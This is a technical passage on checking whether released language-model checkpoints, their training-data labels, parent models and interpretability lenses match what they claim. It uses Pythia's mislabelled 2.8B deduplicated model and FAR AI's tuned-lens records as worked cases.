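If the weights moved in a straight line, r would be 1. If they moved equally far in each interval, with the second movement at right angles to the first, r would be about 1.41. An inserted checkpoint gives a much larger value. No single cutoff works for every series, because weights partly reverse direction during training. In Pythia-70M, Wang and colleagues found that most of the large weight matrices' recent changes had the opposite sign to the change over the next five checkpoints. It therefore makes sense to compare r with its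 values in the rest of the same series.

A reader can also measure the distance between two checkpoints to confirm that training changed the weights. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) reports that 56.3% of the values in a small set of trained add-on weights changed between steps 120 and 150 of one run, with an L2 distance of 0.0787. The two checkpoints are therefore not copies of the same file, but their step numbers could still be wrong.

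The test is weakest early in training, when sister runs that share their initial weights are still very similar and a swapped checkpoint may not stand out. By step 16,000 the cosine similarity between the two original 2.8B models had fallen to 0.476, and a swap would be obvious. The first and last checkpoints are also harder to judge because they have only one neighbour.

For large models, checking a sample of the weights may be enough. *modelDNA* samples 32 blocks of 16,384 values from each weight matrix, always at the same positions in matrices of the same shape and role. For the largest matrices inside Pythia-2.8B's layers, this covers 2% of the values. Comparing such a sample would easily reveal a checkpoint from an unrelated run, but could miss damage to a few weights.

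### A small example

Suppose a model has only three weights and a publisher releases five checkpoints. The first two columns show the correct weights and a sister model's weights. The other three show faulty releases. A user would see only one of these faulty releases, along with the sister model.

| Label | Correct | Sister model | Release A | Release B | Release C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| step1 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
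| step2 | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 2) | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 2) | (2, 1, 0) |
| step3 | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 0, 2) | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 0, 2) | **(2, 2, 6)** |
| step4 | (1, 2, 0) | (2, 0, 3) | (1, 2, 0) | (2, 0, 3) | (1, 2, 0) |
| step5 | (1, 3, 0) | (3, 0, 3) | **(1, 1, 0)** | (3, 0, 3) | (1, 3, 0) |

In release A, the last label holds the first checkpoint again. The hashes for step1 and step5 are equal, so the distinct-hash gate catches it. Nothing matches the sister model, and the distances look normal: each checkpoint is 1 away from the next, and r is 1.41 throughout. (This works because the invented weights move almost in a circle. In a real series, repeats often sit next to each other and show up as a distance of zero.)

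Release B is the sister model under the wrong name. All five hashes differ and r is again 1.41 throughout, so a reader can find the error only by comparing the release with the sister model.

The third checkpoint in release C comes from an unpublished run, so its hash matches nothing in either series. Its distance from its neighbours still sets it apart. It is about 6.08 from each of them, while they are only 1.41 apart, so r, the sum of its distances to the two neighbours divided by the distance between them, is 8.6. Its cosine similarity with each neighbour is 0.40, compared with 0.80 between the neighbours.

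### Run the model

A file can pass every check so far and still produce the wrong model in memory. *Plumbline* (2026), a study of how to validate language-model training, describes how loading code for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b swapped the rows and columns of one matrix in each of the model's 32 "experts" (parallel subnetworks). The matrices were square, so no shape check failed. Training started at a loss of 17.08, compared with 1.48 when the model is loaded correctly.

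Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and a model that gave every token in that vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of about 12. Anyone who knew the expected figure would have seen the problem immediately. But the loss fell during training, and the run passed automatic checks that tested whether training was stable but didn't test the loss value itself. A functional test therefore needs a published number to compare with, measured using the same text, tokenizer and scoring method.

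Published results to compare a checkpoint against are not always available. Wang and colleagues found no public training logs or official evaluations for Pythia-14M and 31M. For the larger models, they use EleutherAI's official scores only to follow trends, because those scores were produced with an older version of the testing software. If a reader runs the current version and gets a slightly different score, the difference is therefore little evidence about the weights.

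Functional tests are good at detecting a badly damaged model, or one from a very different stage of training, but poor at telling similar runs apart. *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* (teys7007) describes a 160M model trained from scratch with another random seed. Its loss stays within 0.056 of the official model's from step 2,000 onward. Even a legitimate restart causes some variation. The public log for the 410M model joins two runs whose losses differ by up to 0.019 where they overlap. A test with enough tolerance for such differences could easily pass a model trained with the wrong seed.

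### What to compare with

Matching hashes prove only that two files are identical, not where either came from. A hash also cannot recover a missing original. No earlier commit holds the right weights for the stray 1B checkpoint, and Wang and colleagues conclude that users cannot repair it, so a reader can only leave it out.

Retraining the model may not supply a reference to check against. Li used the original software versions and started from a published step-0 checkpoint, yet could not reproduce later weights exactly. For the 70M deduplicated model, the cosine similarity with EleutherAI's checkpoint had fallen to 0.933 after 1,000 steps. A hash comparison would have failed even though the reproduction was honest.

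The best time to record reference values for a checkpoint is during training. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) trained each small model twice from the same seed. The first run recorded the model's loss, weight norm (the overall size of the weights) and hash every 100 steps, but saved no checkpoints. The second run saved checkpoints only at the steps that were needed, and the software stopped without producing one if the hash, loss or norm differed from the first run. This method requires training that gives exactly the same result each time, which is harder to achieve on many processors.

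A reader who relies on a publisher's hashes must still trust the publisher. *SciCheck* (2026) proposes that the publisher commit to hashes as training proceeds, before learning which parts of the run a verifier will inspect. The verifier then reruns a few randomly chosen segments from their starting checkpoints and measures how close the results are to the recorded weights. This gives evidence that the training took place, which a signed list of hashes alone cannot do. The proposal came too late for Pythia, and users of most public series have only the published files and any surviving logs.

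The table shows which defects each check finds. "File hash" means a comparison with the host's current record, and "tensor hash" means a comparison between two copies of the same checkpoint.

| Defect | Fixed commit | File hash | Tensor hash | Distinct hashes | Sister models | Neighbour distance | Functional test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch changes after the study | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Rarely |
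| Damaged download | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Conversion changed the values | No | No | Yes | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Same weights under several labels | No | No | No | Yes | No | Often | Sometimes |
| Sister model's weights at the same steps | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Rarely |
| One checkpoint from an unpublished run | No | No | No | No | No | Usually | Rarely |
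| Correct file, loaded wrongly | No | No | Only if taken after loading | No | No | No | Usually |
| Correct order, but wrong training data | No | No | No | No | No | No | Rarely |

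## How can one test which data and which parent model a checkpoint came from?

A checkpoint series can pass every check for damaged, duplicated or misordered checkpoints and still be labeled with the wrong training data. The Pythia models released as 14M and 31M had this problem until February 2026. To catch such an error, a researcher needs evidence from the model itself about which data it was trained on or which earlier model its weights came from.

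The best test case is `pythia-2.8b-deduped`. Its checkpoints are distinct and in order, and it seemed to be the one model of the 2.8B pair without problems. Two unrelated methods now indicate that it was trained on the standard Pile rather than the deduplicated version, despite its name.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, measured how well the deduplicated Pythia models remember each part of their training text. They left out the 2.8B model because of "a potential mismatch" between its checkpoints and the documented data order. They do not explain how they noticed this, but their method is well suited to detecting such a mismatch, because a model usually gets better at predicting a batch of text right after training on it. If the documented order is wrong, the improvement will not appear at the documented step.

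### Retrain the model and compare

A model retrained from the same starting weights on the same text in the same order should stay close to the original, while different text should push it further away. In February 2026, Li used this idea to test the 2.8B model. Li trained on each version of the Pile in a separate run and compared the results with the published checkpoint, using cosine similarity and L2 distance. Every run started from EleutherAI's own step-0 checkpoint of the deduplicated model, so differences in the random starting weights could not affect the result. EleutherAI confirmed which of two software environments it had used for the original training.

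Li could not copy the original hardware. Before each update, the software averages the gradients (the suggested changes to the weights) over the whole batch. EleutherAI split this work among 64 GPUs, and each handled its share in one pass. Li had 8 or 16 GPUs, so each had to make several passes and add up the results, which is called gradient accumulation. Computers round after every addition, so grouping the same numbers differently gives slightly different totals, and these differences grow as training continues.

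| Hardware | Rounds per update | Cosine, standard | Cosine, deduplicated | L2, standard | L2, deduplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 A40 GPUs | 8 | 0.999994 | 0.999992 | 2.36 | 2.63 |
| 8 A40 GPUs | 16 | 0.999992 | 0.999990 | 2.72 | 3.00 |
| 8 A40 GPUs | 32 | 0.999984 | 0.999982 | 3.75 | 3.93 |
| 8 A100 GPUs | 8 | 0.999992 | 0.999990 | 2.69 | 3.01 |
| 8 A40 GPUs, newer software | 16 | 0.999991 | 0.999990 | 2.73 | 2.98 |

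Li concludes that gradient accumulation affects the quality of a reproduction more than anything else tested. Cutting the accumulation rounds from 32 to 8 reduced the distance for the standard Pile from 3.75 to 2.36. But the A100 run also used 8 rounds, and its distance of 2.69 was only slightly better than the 2.72 from 16 rounds on the same number of A40s. The number of GPUs probably matters too.

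Training on the standard Pile came slightly closer to the published model in all five settings. The cosines differ only in the sixth decimal place, and the L2 distances differ by 0.18 to 0.32, or about 5% to 12%. Gradient accumulation had a much larger effect than the choice of data, but the comparison is still valid because both runs in each row used the same hardware and the same number of rounds.

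Chance is harder to rule out as the cause of the gaps, because Li did not repeat any of the 2.8B runs with a different shuffle of the data and so has no direct estimate of the noise at that size. The table gives a rough idea of part of that noise. Switching from 8 A40s to 8 A100s, or to newer software, moved the L2 distance by at most 0.03, much less than the smallest gap between datasets. However, the five rows are not independent tests, because they share the same starting weights and the same two streams of text. If the standard Pile came out ahead by luck in one row, it would probably do so in all of them.

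As a control, Li ran the same comparison on Pythia-70M-deduped, whose training data was not in doubt. This time the deduplicated Pile came closer, with an L2 distance of 3.89 after 128 steps, compared with 5.06 for the standard Pile. After 1,000 steps the distances were 113 and 122. The procedure therefore does not always favour the standard Pile, but one control on a much smaller model can't show how often it is correct.

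In another experiment at 70M, Li trained on a version of the deduplicated Pile that EleutherAI had published without shuffling it in advance. The distance after 128 steps was 5.14, as large as when training on the wrong text. The 2.8B result could therefore mean that EleutherAI used the deduplicated Pile in an undocumented order. However, a third ordering of the deduplicated text gave 3.93, almost as close as the default, and Li does not explain why the two reorderings gave such different results.

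Finally, Li compared the disputed model with the v0 release of the 2.8B pair, which came from separate training runs. At all four steps compared, the disputed model was closer to the standard v0 model than to the deduplicated one, with cosines of 0.456 and 0.418 at the end of training. Li calls this signal extremely noisy. At step 64,000, for example, the two v0 models, which had trained on different data, were closer to each other (0.367) than either was to the disputed model (0.330 and 0.307). Other differences between the old and new runs must have mattered more than the data at that point.

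Li calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive". That seems right for retraining alone. The direction of the result is consistent, but the experiment does not rule out a different order of the deduplicated text.

### Look for traces of the training order

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the training data as evidence. Language models tend to remember recent training text better than older text. Lesci and colleagues found this effect in Pythia, where the last batches of the first pass through the data left the strongest traces. So a model trained on passages in a particular order should, on average, give slightly higher probability to the later ones.

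The test takes a sample of training passages. For each passage x, it needs the step t at which the original model trained on x, and the log-likelihood of x under the model being tested, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text. The basic statistic is

ρ(log p(x), t)

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. To compute it, one ranks the passages by likelihood and again by training step, then measures how well the two rankings agree. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and a value near 0 means no relation.

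The null hypothesis is that the tested model is independent of the training run that produced the order. It can be true even if the model trained on the same documents, as long as they were shuffled separately. Since the original publisher shuffled the data at random, every assignment of passages to steps was equally likely. With five passages there are 120 possible orders, so an unrelated model would match the real order perfectly one time in 120. With a large sample, a standard formula gives the p-value, which is the probability that an unrelated model would reach a correlation at least as high as the observed one. The p-value is exact because the shuffle was random, and it requires no assumptions about what the documents contain or how the tested model works.

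Some passages are much easier to predict than others whenever they appear in training. A software licence, for example, is more predictable than a poem. To remove this variation, Kuditipudi and colleagues subtract the log-likelihood under a second, *reference* model:

ρ(log p(x) − log p_ref(x), t)

Using a reference model makes a large difference. A test of Pythia-6.9B-deduped against its own training order, with 20 million tokens of text, gave a p-value of 0.21 without a reference model, which is no evidence. With the standard Pythia-6.9B as the reference, the p-value was 8 × 10⁻²⁰. Llama 3 8B, a model from a different family, was a much weaker reference and gave 0.008.

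The reference model must be independent of the order being tested, so a mislabelled reference can weaken the test. Suppose a researcher tests for the standard Pile order and picks `pythia-2.8b-deduped` as the reference because of its name. If that model was actually trained on the standard Pile, the subtraction will remove part of the signal the researcher is looking for.

Kuditipudi and colleagues ran this test on the disputed model itself. The table shows p-values for five Pythia models, each tested against both training orders.

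| Model | Standard Pile order | Deduplicated Pile order |
|---|---|---|
| `pythia-1.4b-deduped` | 0.96 | 5.4 × 10⁻²³ |
| `pythia-2.8b-deduped-v0` | 0.73 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷⁹ |
| `pythia-2.8b-deduped` | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.91 |
| `pythia-12b-deduped` | 0.93 | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁸ |
| `pythia-2.8b` | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶² | 0.35 |

The 2.8B model is the only one with "deduped" in its name that fits the standard order. The test used a sample of 100,000 passages, so a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰ implies a correlation of only about 0.05, but chance would almost never produce a correlation that large. The p-value of 0.91 for the deduplicated order is informative because the same test easily detected that order in the v0 model of the same size. Without that comparison, the test might have missed a real connection. The last row adds little, because the `pythia-2.8b` repository held copies or near-copies of the disputed model's weights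 at the time.

This result fills the main gap in the retraining evidence, because training on the deduplicated Pile in a different order would not make the model's likelihoods follow the order of the standard Pile. Together, the two methods leave little doubt that the weights published as `pythia-2.8b-deduped` came from training on the standard Pile. They do not show how the mistake happened. EleutherAI may have started the run with the wrong dataset or uploaded a standard run under the wrong name. Li credits the original suspicion to "some researchers" without naming them, so they may or may not be Kuditipudi and colleagues.

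Anyone who used the published deduplicated data to look up what the disputed model had read by a given step looked up the wrong text. However, the split files in the standard model's repository were copies of the disputed model at the same steps, so they held a model trained on the standard Pile, as their label said. Studies that loaded those files may therefore have named the right training data.

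The traces of training order also survive further training. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 versions of Pythia models that other people had fine-tuned on new data, and 12 fine-tuned versions of OLMo models. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but four of the Pythia versions, and below 10⁻⁴ for every OLMo version. The four exceptions were among the smallest models in the test, and three had become much worse at predicting the original training text. To check for false alarms, the researchers tested six models that had not trained on either Pythia order, and every p-value was above 0.1.

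A positive result therefore links a model to a training run, but the model may be a descendant of that run. Somebody could have trained a standard-Pile model further before uploading it as `pythia-2.8b-deduped`, although nothing suggests this.

### Why similar behaviour is weak evidence

Comparing two models' outputs is a simpler test, but it can wrongly link models trained separately on similar data. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied an earlier output-based test to Pythia-1.4B and found a similarity of 0.80 with the deduplicated 1.4B model, which was trained separately, but only 0.77 with a fine-tuned version of Pythia-1.4B itself. Under that test, the two separately trained models would have counted as related, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵.

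In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found the same problem when they compared 32 models. They gave each model 250 factual prompts and compared the words that its late layers favoured. The average overlap was 0.48 between models trained separately on identical data and 0.39 between models fine-tuned from a shared base. Correcting for differences in vocabulary reduced these averages to 0.35 and 0.33. High similarity can therefore come from shared data, shared weights or both.

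### Compare the weights

Tests on weights check whether two models descend from the same starting weights. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, count two models as independent if they began from separate random initializations. Two models can therefore be independent even if they trained on the same data, or if one was *distilled* from the other, meaning it was trained from scratch to imitate the other's outputs.

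One test for shared ancestry compares the hidden units in two models' feed-forward layers. The numbering of these units is arbitrary, since shuffling them and rearranging the connected weights to match would not change the model's outputs. If two models share an ancestor, unit 17 of one will usually still resemble unit 17 of the other, even after a lot of further training. There is no particular connection between same-numbered units in models that started from separate random weights.

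The test works in four steps:

1. Take the weights that feed into each hidden unit in a given layer of both models.
2. Pair every unit in one model with a unit in the other, choosing the pairing that gives the highest total cosine similarity.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the numbers of the paired units. If the models are independent, the pairing is a random shuffle and the correlation is near 0. If they are related, it is close to 1.
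4. Convert the correlation to a p-value and combine the p-values from all layers.

As in the training-order test, the p-value is exact because a random shuffle has a known distribution. Here the randomness comes from the initial weights instead of the data.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same design as Meta's language model Llama 7B. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related. The combined p-value was negligible for all 69, and in the examples they list it was too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, started from Llama 2 and was trained on 750 billion more tokens. The researchers also trained two OLMo models on the same data with different initial weights and data orders, and the test correctly found no relation between them.

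Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could easily defeat this version of the test by shuffling the hidden units after training, because unit 17 in one model might then correspond to unit 4,102 in the other. Zhu and colleagues built a second version for layers in which two weight matrices feed each hidden unit. It pairs the two models' units twice, once using each matrix's outputs, and checks whether the pairings agree. Any shuffle that leaves the model working should move both sets of outputs in the same way, so it shouldn't affect the result. The second version doesn't guarantee an exact p-value, but its results for 141 independent model pairs were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be.

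The second version also works when one model is a *pruned* copy of another, made by removing some of the weights. Meta made the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 by pruning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The test identified which layers of the larger model had probably supplied the layers of the smaller one, even though pruning had also cut the hidden units per layer from 14,336 to 8,192.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid the pairing of units. For each feed-forward layer, they multiply the matrix that leads out of the hidden units, W_out, by the one that leads in, W_in. If P is a shuffle of the hidden units, then

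(W_out Pᵀ)(P W_in) = W_out W_in

so the shuffle cancels out. The product contains a component that most trained models share, and they subtract it because it reveals nothing about ancestry. They then compute the cosine similarity between what remains in each layer of the two models and average the results. A score near 1 indicates a shared ancestor, and a score near 0 indicates none.

They measured how different changes affect this score in small models based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model:

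| Change to the original model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Storing the weights with less precision | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuning for one pass through the data | 0.980 |
| Pruning 30% to 70% of the weights | 0.937 |
| None: a distilled copy trained from scratch | 0.002 |
| None: a separately trained model | 0.003 |

On public models related to Llama 2, the score was above 0.99 for two fine-tuned versions but only 0.336 for CodeLlama, which had much more additional training. Even CodeLlama stood out clearly, since seven unrelated models of similar design scored 0.0004 or less. The statistical guarantee is weaker than this gap suggests, because Thakur and Khoury set their threshold using known unrelated models, and with seven the formal p-value can't go below 1 in 8. Their method also requires both models to have the same depth and width, so it could not compare the Llama models of different sizes.

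Deliberate disguise is a bigger problem than ordinary fine-tuning. In one experiment on small networks, Thakur and Khoury altered the weights to lower the score. Bringing it down to the threshold made the model only 1.5% worse at its task. A low score is therefore not strong evidence of independence if somebody had a reason to hide the connection.

None of these weight tests could have settled the 2.8B question. The original standard and deduplicated models probably started from the same initial weights, so the tests should show them as related even though they trained on different data. The tests would be more useful for the stray checkpoint in the 1B series, where they could show whether the unidentified run that produced it began from the same random weights as the released model.

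### Which model came first?

The tests of Zhu and colleagues and of Thakur and Khoury give the same result regardless of the order of the two models. They cannot distinguish a parent and its fine-tuned child from two children of the same parent. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a third related model, called the witness.

Suppose a parent model has only two weights, both 0, and fine-tuning produces two children at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The directions from the parent to the two children are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. From the first child, the direction to the parent is (−1, 0) and the direction to the other child is (−1, 1). The cosine between these is about 0.71, because both directions reverse the first child's training. If one of two models must be the parent, the better guess is the one from which the measured cosine is lower.

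The researchers tested this rule on 176 language models from 16 families, and it picked the parent stated on the models' Hub pages in 95.3% of cases. Those pages could themselves be wrong. The evaluation took about 8 hours on one GPU. The rule can fail when two children moved in similar directions, or when the child moved much less than the witness did.

Fine-tuning data may offer another way to tell which of two related models is the parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) is based on the expectation that a child inherits its parent's improvement on the parent's fine-tuning text, but that the parent shows no similar improvement on text that only the child trained on.

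### Which test to use

The choice depends mainly on what the publisher has released and what the researcher wants to know.

| | Retraining | Training order | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Initial weights, candidate datasets, training code and a later checkpoint | The model's likelihoods and the ordered training data | The weights of both models |
| Cost | High for large models | About 75 minutes on one GPU to score a million short passages with a 6.9B model | Low: no training needed |
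| A positive result shows | One dataset reproduces the checkpoint better than another | The model depends on a particular training run | The two models share starting weights |
| Main weakness | Small gaps and no exact p-value | Weak signal in small models | Says nothing about the training data |

The training-order test can work without access to the weights. If an online service returns only text, a researcher can estimate the likelihoods by sampling answers repeatedly. But few publishers besides EleutherAI release their training data in order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a publisher who cannot share everything could disclose the order of one part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

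Model size affects the choice between retraining and the training-order test. Lesci and colleagues found no lasting memory of individual batches in Pythia-70M, and stronger memory in larger models. The order test may therefore detect nothing in models as small as Pythia-14M and 31M, even when the label is right, but retraining them takes little enough compute to repeat with several shuffles of the data. Retraining a 6.9B or 12B model takes far more compute, but the order test gave its clearest results at those sizes.

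## Do released lenses match the models they name?

People usually download a lens and its model from different repositories. Even if the model is labeled correctly, the maker of the lens may have fitted it to another version. This problem affects both the tuned lens (2023) and the newer Jacobian lens. Many published lens files include too little information for a user to confirm the match.

### What ties a lens to one set of weights

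The simplest lens is called the logit lens. Let h be the residual stream at one token position after layer ℓ. The logit lens passes h directly through the model's final normalization (a rescaling step) and its unembedding matrix W_U, as *J-Space* explains:

logit lens(h) = W_U · norm(h)

Everything in the formula comes from the loaded model, so this lens needs no file of its own and there is nothing to mismatch.

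The logit lens can read early layers badly, because the same information may appear "rotated, shifted, or stretched" from one layer to the next, according to FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens*, the documentation of the software library for tuned lenses. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, therefore train a correction for each layer:

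tuned lens(h) = W_U · norm(h + A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)

Here A_ℓ is a matrix and b_ℓ is a list of offsets, which together make an *affine* map. If both are zero, the result is the logit lens. Training adjusts only A_ℓ and b_ℓ, to bring the lens's predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones.

The tuned lens's correction works only in the coordinates of the model it was fitted to. Swapping the first two coordinates of the residual stream throughout a model, and adjusting every matrix that reads or writes them, leaves the model's outputs unchanged. The logit lens's outputs also stay the same, because it uses the altered model's own unembedding. But a tuned lens fitted before the swap would apply the first coordinate's correction to the second coordinate's contents. The coordinates of separately trained models differ far more than this. Fine-tuning usually changes the coordinates less, but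 it can change the later layers, whose effect A_ℓ and b_ℓ approximate.

As with model weights, matching shapes are only weak evidence that a lens belongs to the model it names. GPT-2, Meta's OPT-125M and Pythia-160M all have 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers, so a lens for one would fit any of the three. Their lens files are also the same size, 28,353,795 bytes.

### What a lens configuration records

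FAR AI, a research organization, hosts a public collection of tuned lenses on the Hub. Each lens has a weight file and a configuration. At one point the configuration for the v0 release of Pythia-160M-deduped contained these fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `base_model_name_or_path` | `EleutherAI/pythia-160m-deduped-v0` | The model's Hub name or local folder |
| `d_model` | 768 | Width of the residual stream |
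| `num_hidden_layers` | 12 | Number of layers in the model |
| `bias` | true | Whether the corrections include offsets |
| `base_model_revision` | `7e57cc97…` | Commit in the model's repository |
| `unemebd_hash` (misspelt) | `922e5aee…` | Hash of the unembedding matrix |
| `lens_type` | `linear_tuned_lens` | Kind of lens to build |

Only the revision and the hash can distinguish two versions of a model with the same name and shape. The revision covers every file in the repository, but it's useful only if the user loads the model from that repository. The hash works on any copy, including one on a local disk, but it covers only one matrix.

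The library computes this hash with `unembedding_hash()`, which is meant "to identify the model" according to Tuned Lens' *tuned_lens.nn.unembed*. That page does not specify whether a mismatch stops the program, triggers a warning or has no effect, so the safest approach is to compute `Unembed(model).unembedding_hash()` and check the result against the configuration.

None of the fields describes the text used to fit the lens. The file listing in levmckinney's *Remove migration utils* includes two lenses for Llama-2-13B-chat, one of them in a subfolder called `hh-rlhf`, also the name of an Anthropic dataset of conversations. The two lenses' weight files have different hashes, but their configurations are identical.

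Tuned Lens' *Training and evaluating lenses* instructs contributors to include the dataset and the training command in the description of their pull request (a proposed change to a repository). A user who downloads only the lens does not get this information. The instructions also don't call for the model's revision.

### How the public collection lost its hashes

In *Lens Migration*, Lev McKinney, a co-author of the tuned lens paper, converted 14 of the lenses to a new format. The old files included a copy of the model's final normalization and unembedding. The new ones contain only the corrections, and the software takes the other parts from whichever model the user loads. This cut the GPT-2 file by about 154 megabytes, to 28 megabytes. But it also removed the best evidence of which unembedding the lens was fitted with, leaving only a hash.

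The conversion stored that hash under the key "unemebd_hash" instead of "unembed_hash". The typo probably came from the library, because McKinney's script does not contain the key and calls the library's function to save the lens. The script also looked up the model's current revision on the Hub and recorded it. Both entries therefore describe the model on the day of the conversion, which may not be the version McKinney's team used for fitting.

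A check in the script makes this less worrying. It fed ten random vectors per layer to the old and new versions of each lens, and stopped the script if any log-probability differed by more than a few ten-thousandths. The old version used its stored unembedding and the new one used the current model's, so any important change to that matrix since fitting should have stopped the script. The check could not detect changes to the model's layers, because the random vectors did not pass through them.

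McKinney then edited 28 configurations in *Remove broken unembeding hashes*, a change that reached the main branch on 21 May 2023, according to the commit history of AlignmentResearch's *tuned-lens* (2023). Afterwards, none of the 28 had both a revision and a hash:

| Recorded | Number | Lenses |
|---|---|---|
| Revision only | 14 | The converted lenses |
| Hash only | 6 | LLaMA, Vicuna and StableVicuna |
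| Neither | 8 | Seven retrained Pythia models and the v0 2.8B model |

The change was still the latest one to the Pythia lenses about two years later, as a file listing from AlignmentResearch shows.

McKinney did not explain what was broken. The misspelling may have been the problem, since a corrected version of the library would no longer recognize the old key. But renaming the key would have fixed that, and the six surviving hashes use the correctly spelled key. The hash values may also have been wrong, perhaps because the software had loaded the matrix with a different number type or processed it before hashing. Another possibility is that the models on the Hub had changed.

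Anyone can investigate this for the 14 converted lenses, because the Git history still contains the deleted hashes. If hashing the model at the recorded revision gives the deleted value, that value was right and the problem was probably the key. If it gives a different value, either the original was wrong or the library now computes hashes differently.

The missing entry matters little for those 14 lenses, because the revision identifies the whole model. The eight with neither entry identify their model only by name. Training logs can help with some of them. The log in Levmckinney's *pythia-6.9b-deduped* (2023) gives a start time of 5 May 2023 and the full command, which names the model but not its revision. A reader could look up where the model's main branch pointed on that date, although the run may have used an older cached copy.

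Small lenses are also cheap to refit. The run logged in Levmckinney's *pythia-160m-deduped* (2023) took less than four hours on one GPU.

The eight include `pythia-2.8b-deduped`, which was almost certainly trained on the standard Pile despite its name. Its lens can still be right, because McKinney fitted it to the weights, not the documentation. But if EleutherAI ever replaced those weights with a model trained on the deduplicated data, the lens's configuration would appear to name the new model.

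EleutherAI's *tuned-lens*, a second collection on the Hub, has only two commits, one of which uploaded the whole folder, so users who start there will not find the history of these changes.

### What a matching hash can miss

The configurations for LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA-13B, have the same unembedding hash, beginning "86cefdfd". The Vicuna entry gives its base model as "vicuna-original-13b", and the entry for StableVicuna, a further variant, gives "vicuna-13b". Neither name includes a Hub account, so they look like local folders, and outsiders can't tell from the names exactly which weights those folders held.

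Fine-tuning may have left Vicuna's unembedding unchanged, either because its developers froze that matrix or because the updates were too small to survive rounding. The folder may instead have contained the original LLaMA weights, or somebody may have copied the hash from one configuration to the other. The two lens files differ, but this doesn't show that they were fitted to different models, since two fits to the same model can also differ. Hashing the unembedding of the public Vicuna model would test the first explanation. If the hash differs from LLaMA's, fine-tuning did change the matrix in that version of Vicuna.

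The Llama 2 models show a similar discrepancy, with base and chat sharing a hash at 7B but not at 13B. If the 13B entries are right, Meta's chat training changed the unembedding at that size, which makes the 7B match more suspicious, though it could still be genuine.

Even a genuine match between unembedding hashes would verify only a small part of the model. In LLaMA-13B, the unembedding holds about 1% of the weights. Fine-tuning could change every layer below it without changing the hash. A hash of all the model's tensors would detect those changes.

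### Test the lens on the wrong model

A functional test can help when the records are missing or ambiguous. Tuned lenses are trained to minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the lens's predictions are from the model's final ones. If the model gives token v the probability p(v) and the lens gives it q(v), then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose there are three tokens and the model's final probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A lens that gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a divergence of about 0.03. One that gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 has a divergence of about 0.63.

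The test starts by running the lens on the model it names and averaging the divergence at each layer over a large sample of text. The library has a command for this, and the example in its documentation uses 16.4 million tokens from the Pile's test set. If the publisher has released divergence figures, results on the same text should be close to them.

Next, the reader runs the same lens on a deliberately wrong model of the same shape. A model that somebody could have confused with the right one, such as the v0 release of the same Pythia size, is more informative than an unrelated model, which makes the test too easy. McKinney once renamed the lens folders to follow a change in EleutherAI's model names, so an old copy of a lens may have a name that now refers to a different model.

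The logit lens provides a baseline for both models. A tuned lens should have a lower divergence than the logit lens on the model it was fitted to, especially in the early and middle layers, and should do clearly worse on the other model. The last few layers are less useful because even the logit lens does well there. If the tuned lens works about equally well on both models, the test can't show which of them it was fitted to. This is most likely with a base model and a lightly fine-tuned version of it.

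A good lens can also fail if the right model is loaded incorrectly. TransformerLens can merge part of the final normalization into the unembedding, but the lens applies that normalization itself. The Tuned Lens tutorial therefore sets `fold_ln=False` to turn this merging off. Merging would also change the unembedding's hash.

### Jacobian lenses

Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) and released a library for fitting it. A *Jacobian* is a table of derivatives. Here it gives the amount by which each number in the final residual stream would change if a number at layer ℓ changed slightly. The model card of Kameshr's *jspace-lenses* gives the formula:

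J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The average covers many prompts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t. The softmax turns scores into probabilities. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix leaves h unchanged and should reproduce the logit lens exactly, so it is a useful check on the code.

J_ℓ summarizes what the layers above ℓ do and is not trained to match the model's predictions. If fine-tuning changes those layers, the correct J_ℓ generally changes too. J_ℓ also depends on the text used for the average. Anthropic used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens for the lenses in its paper.

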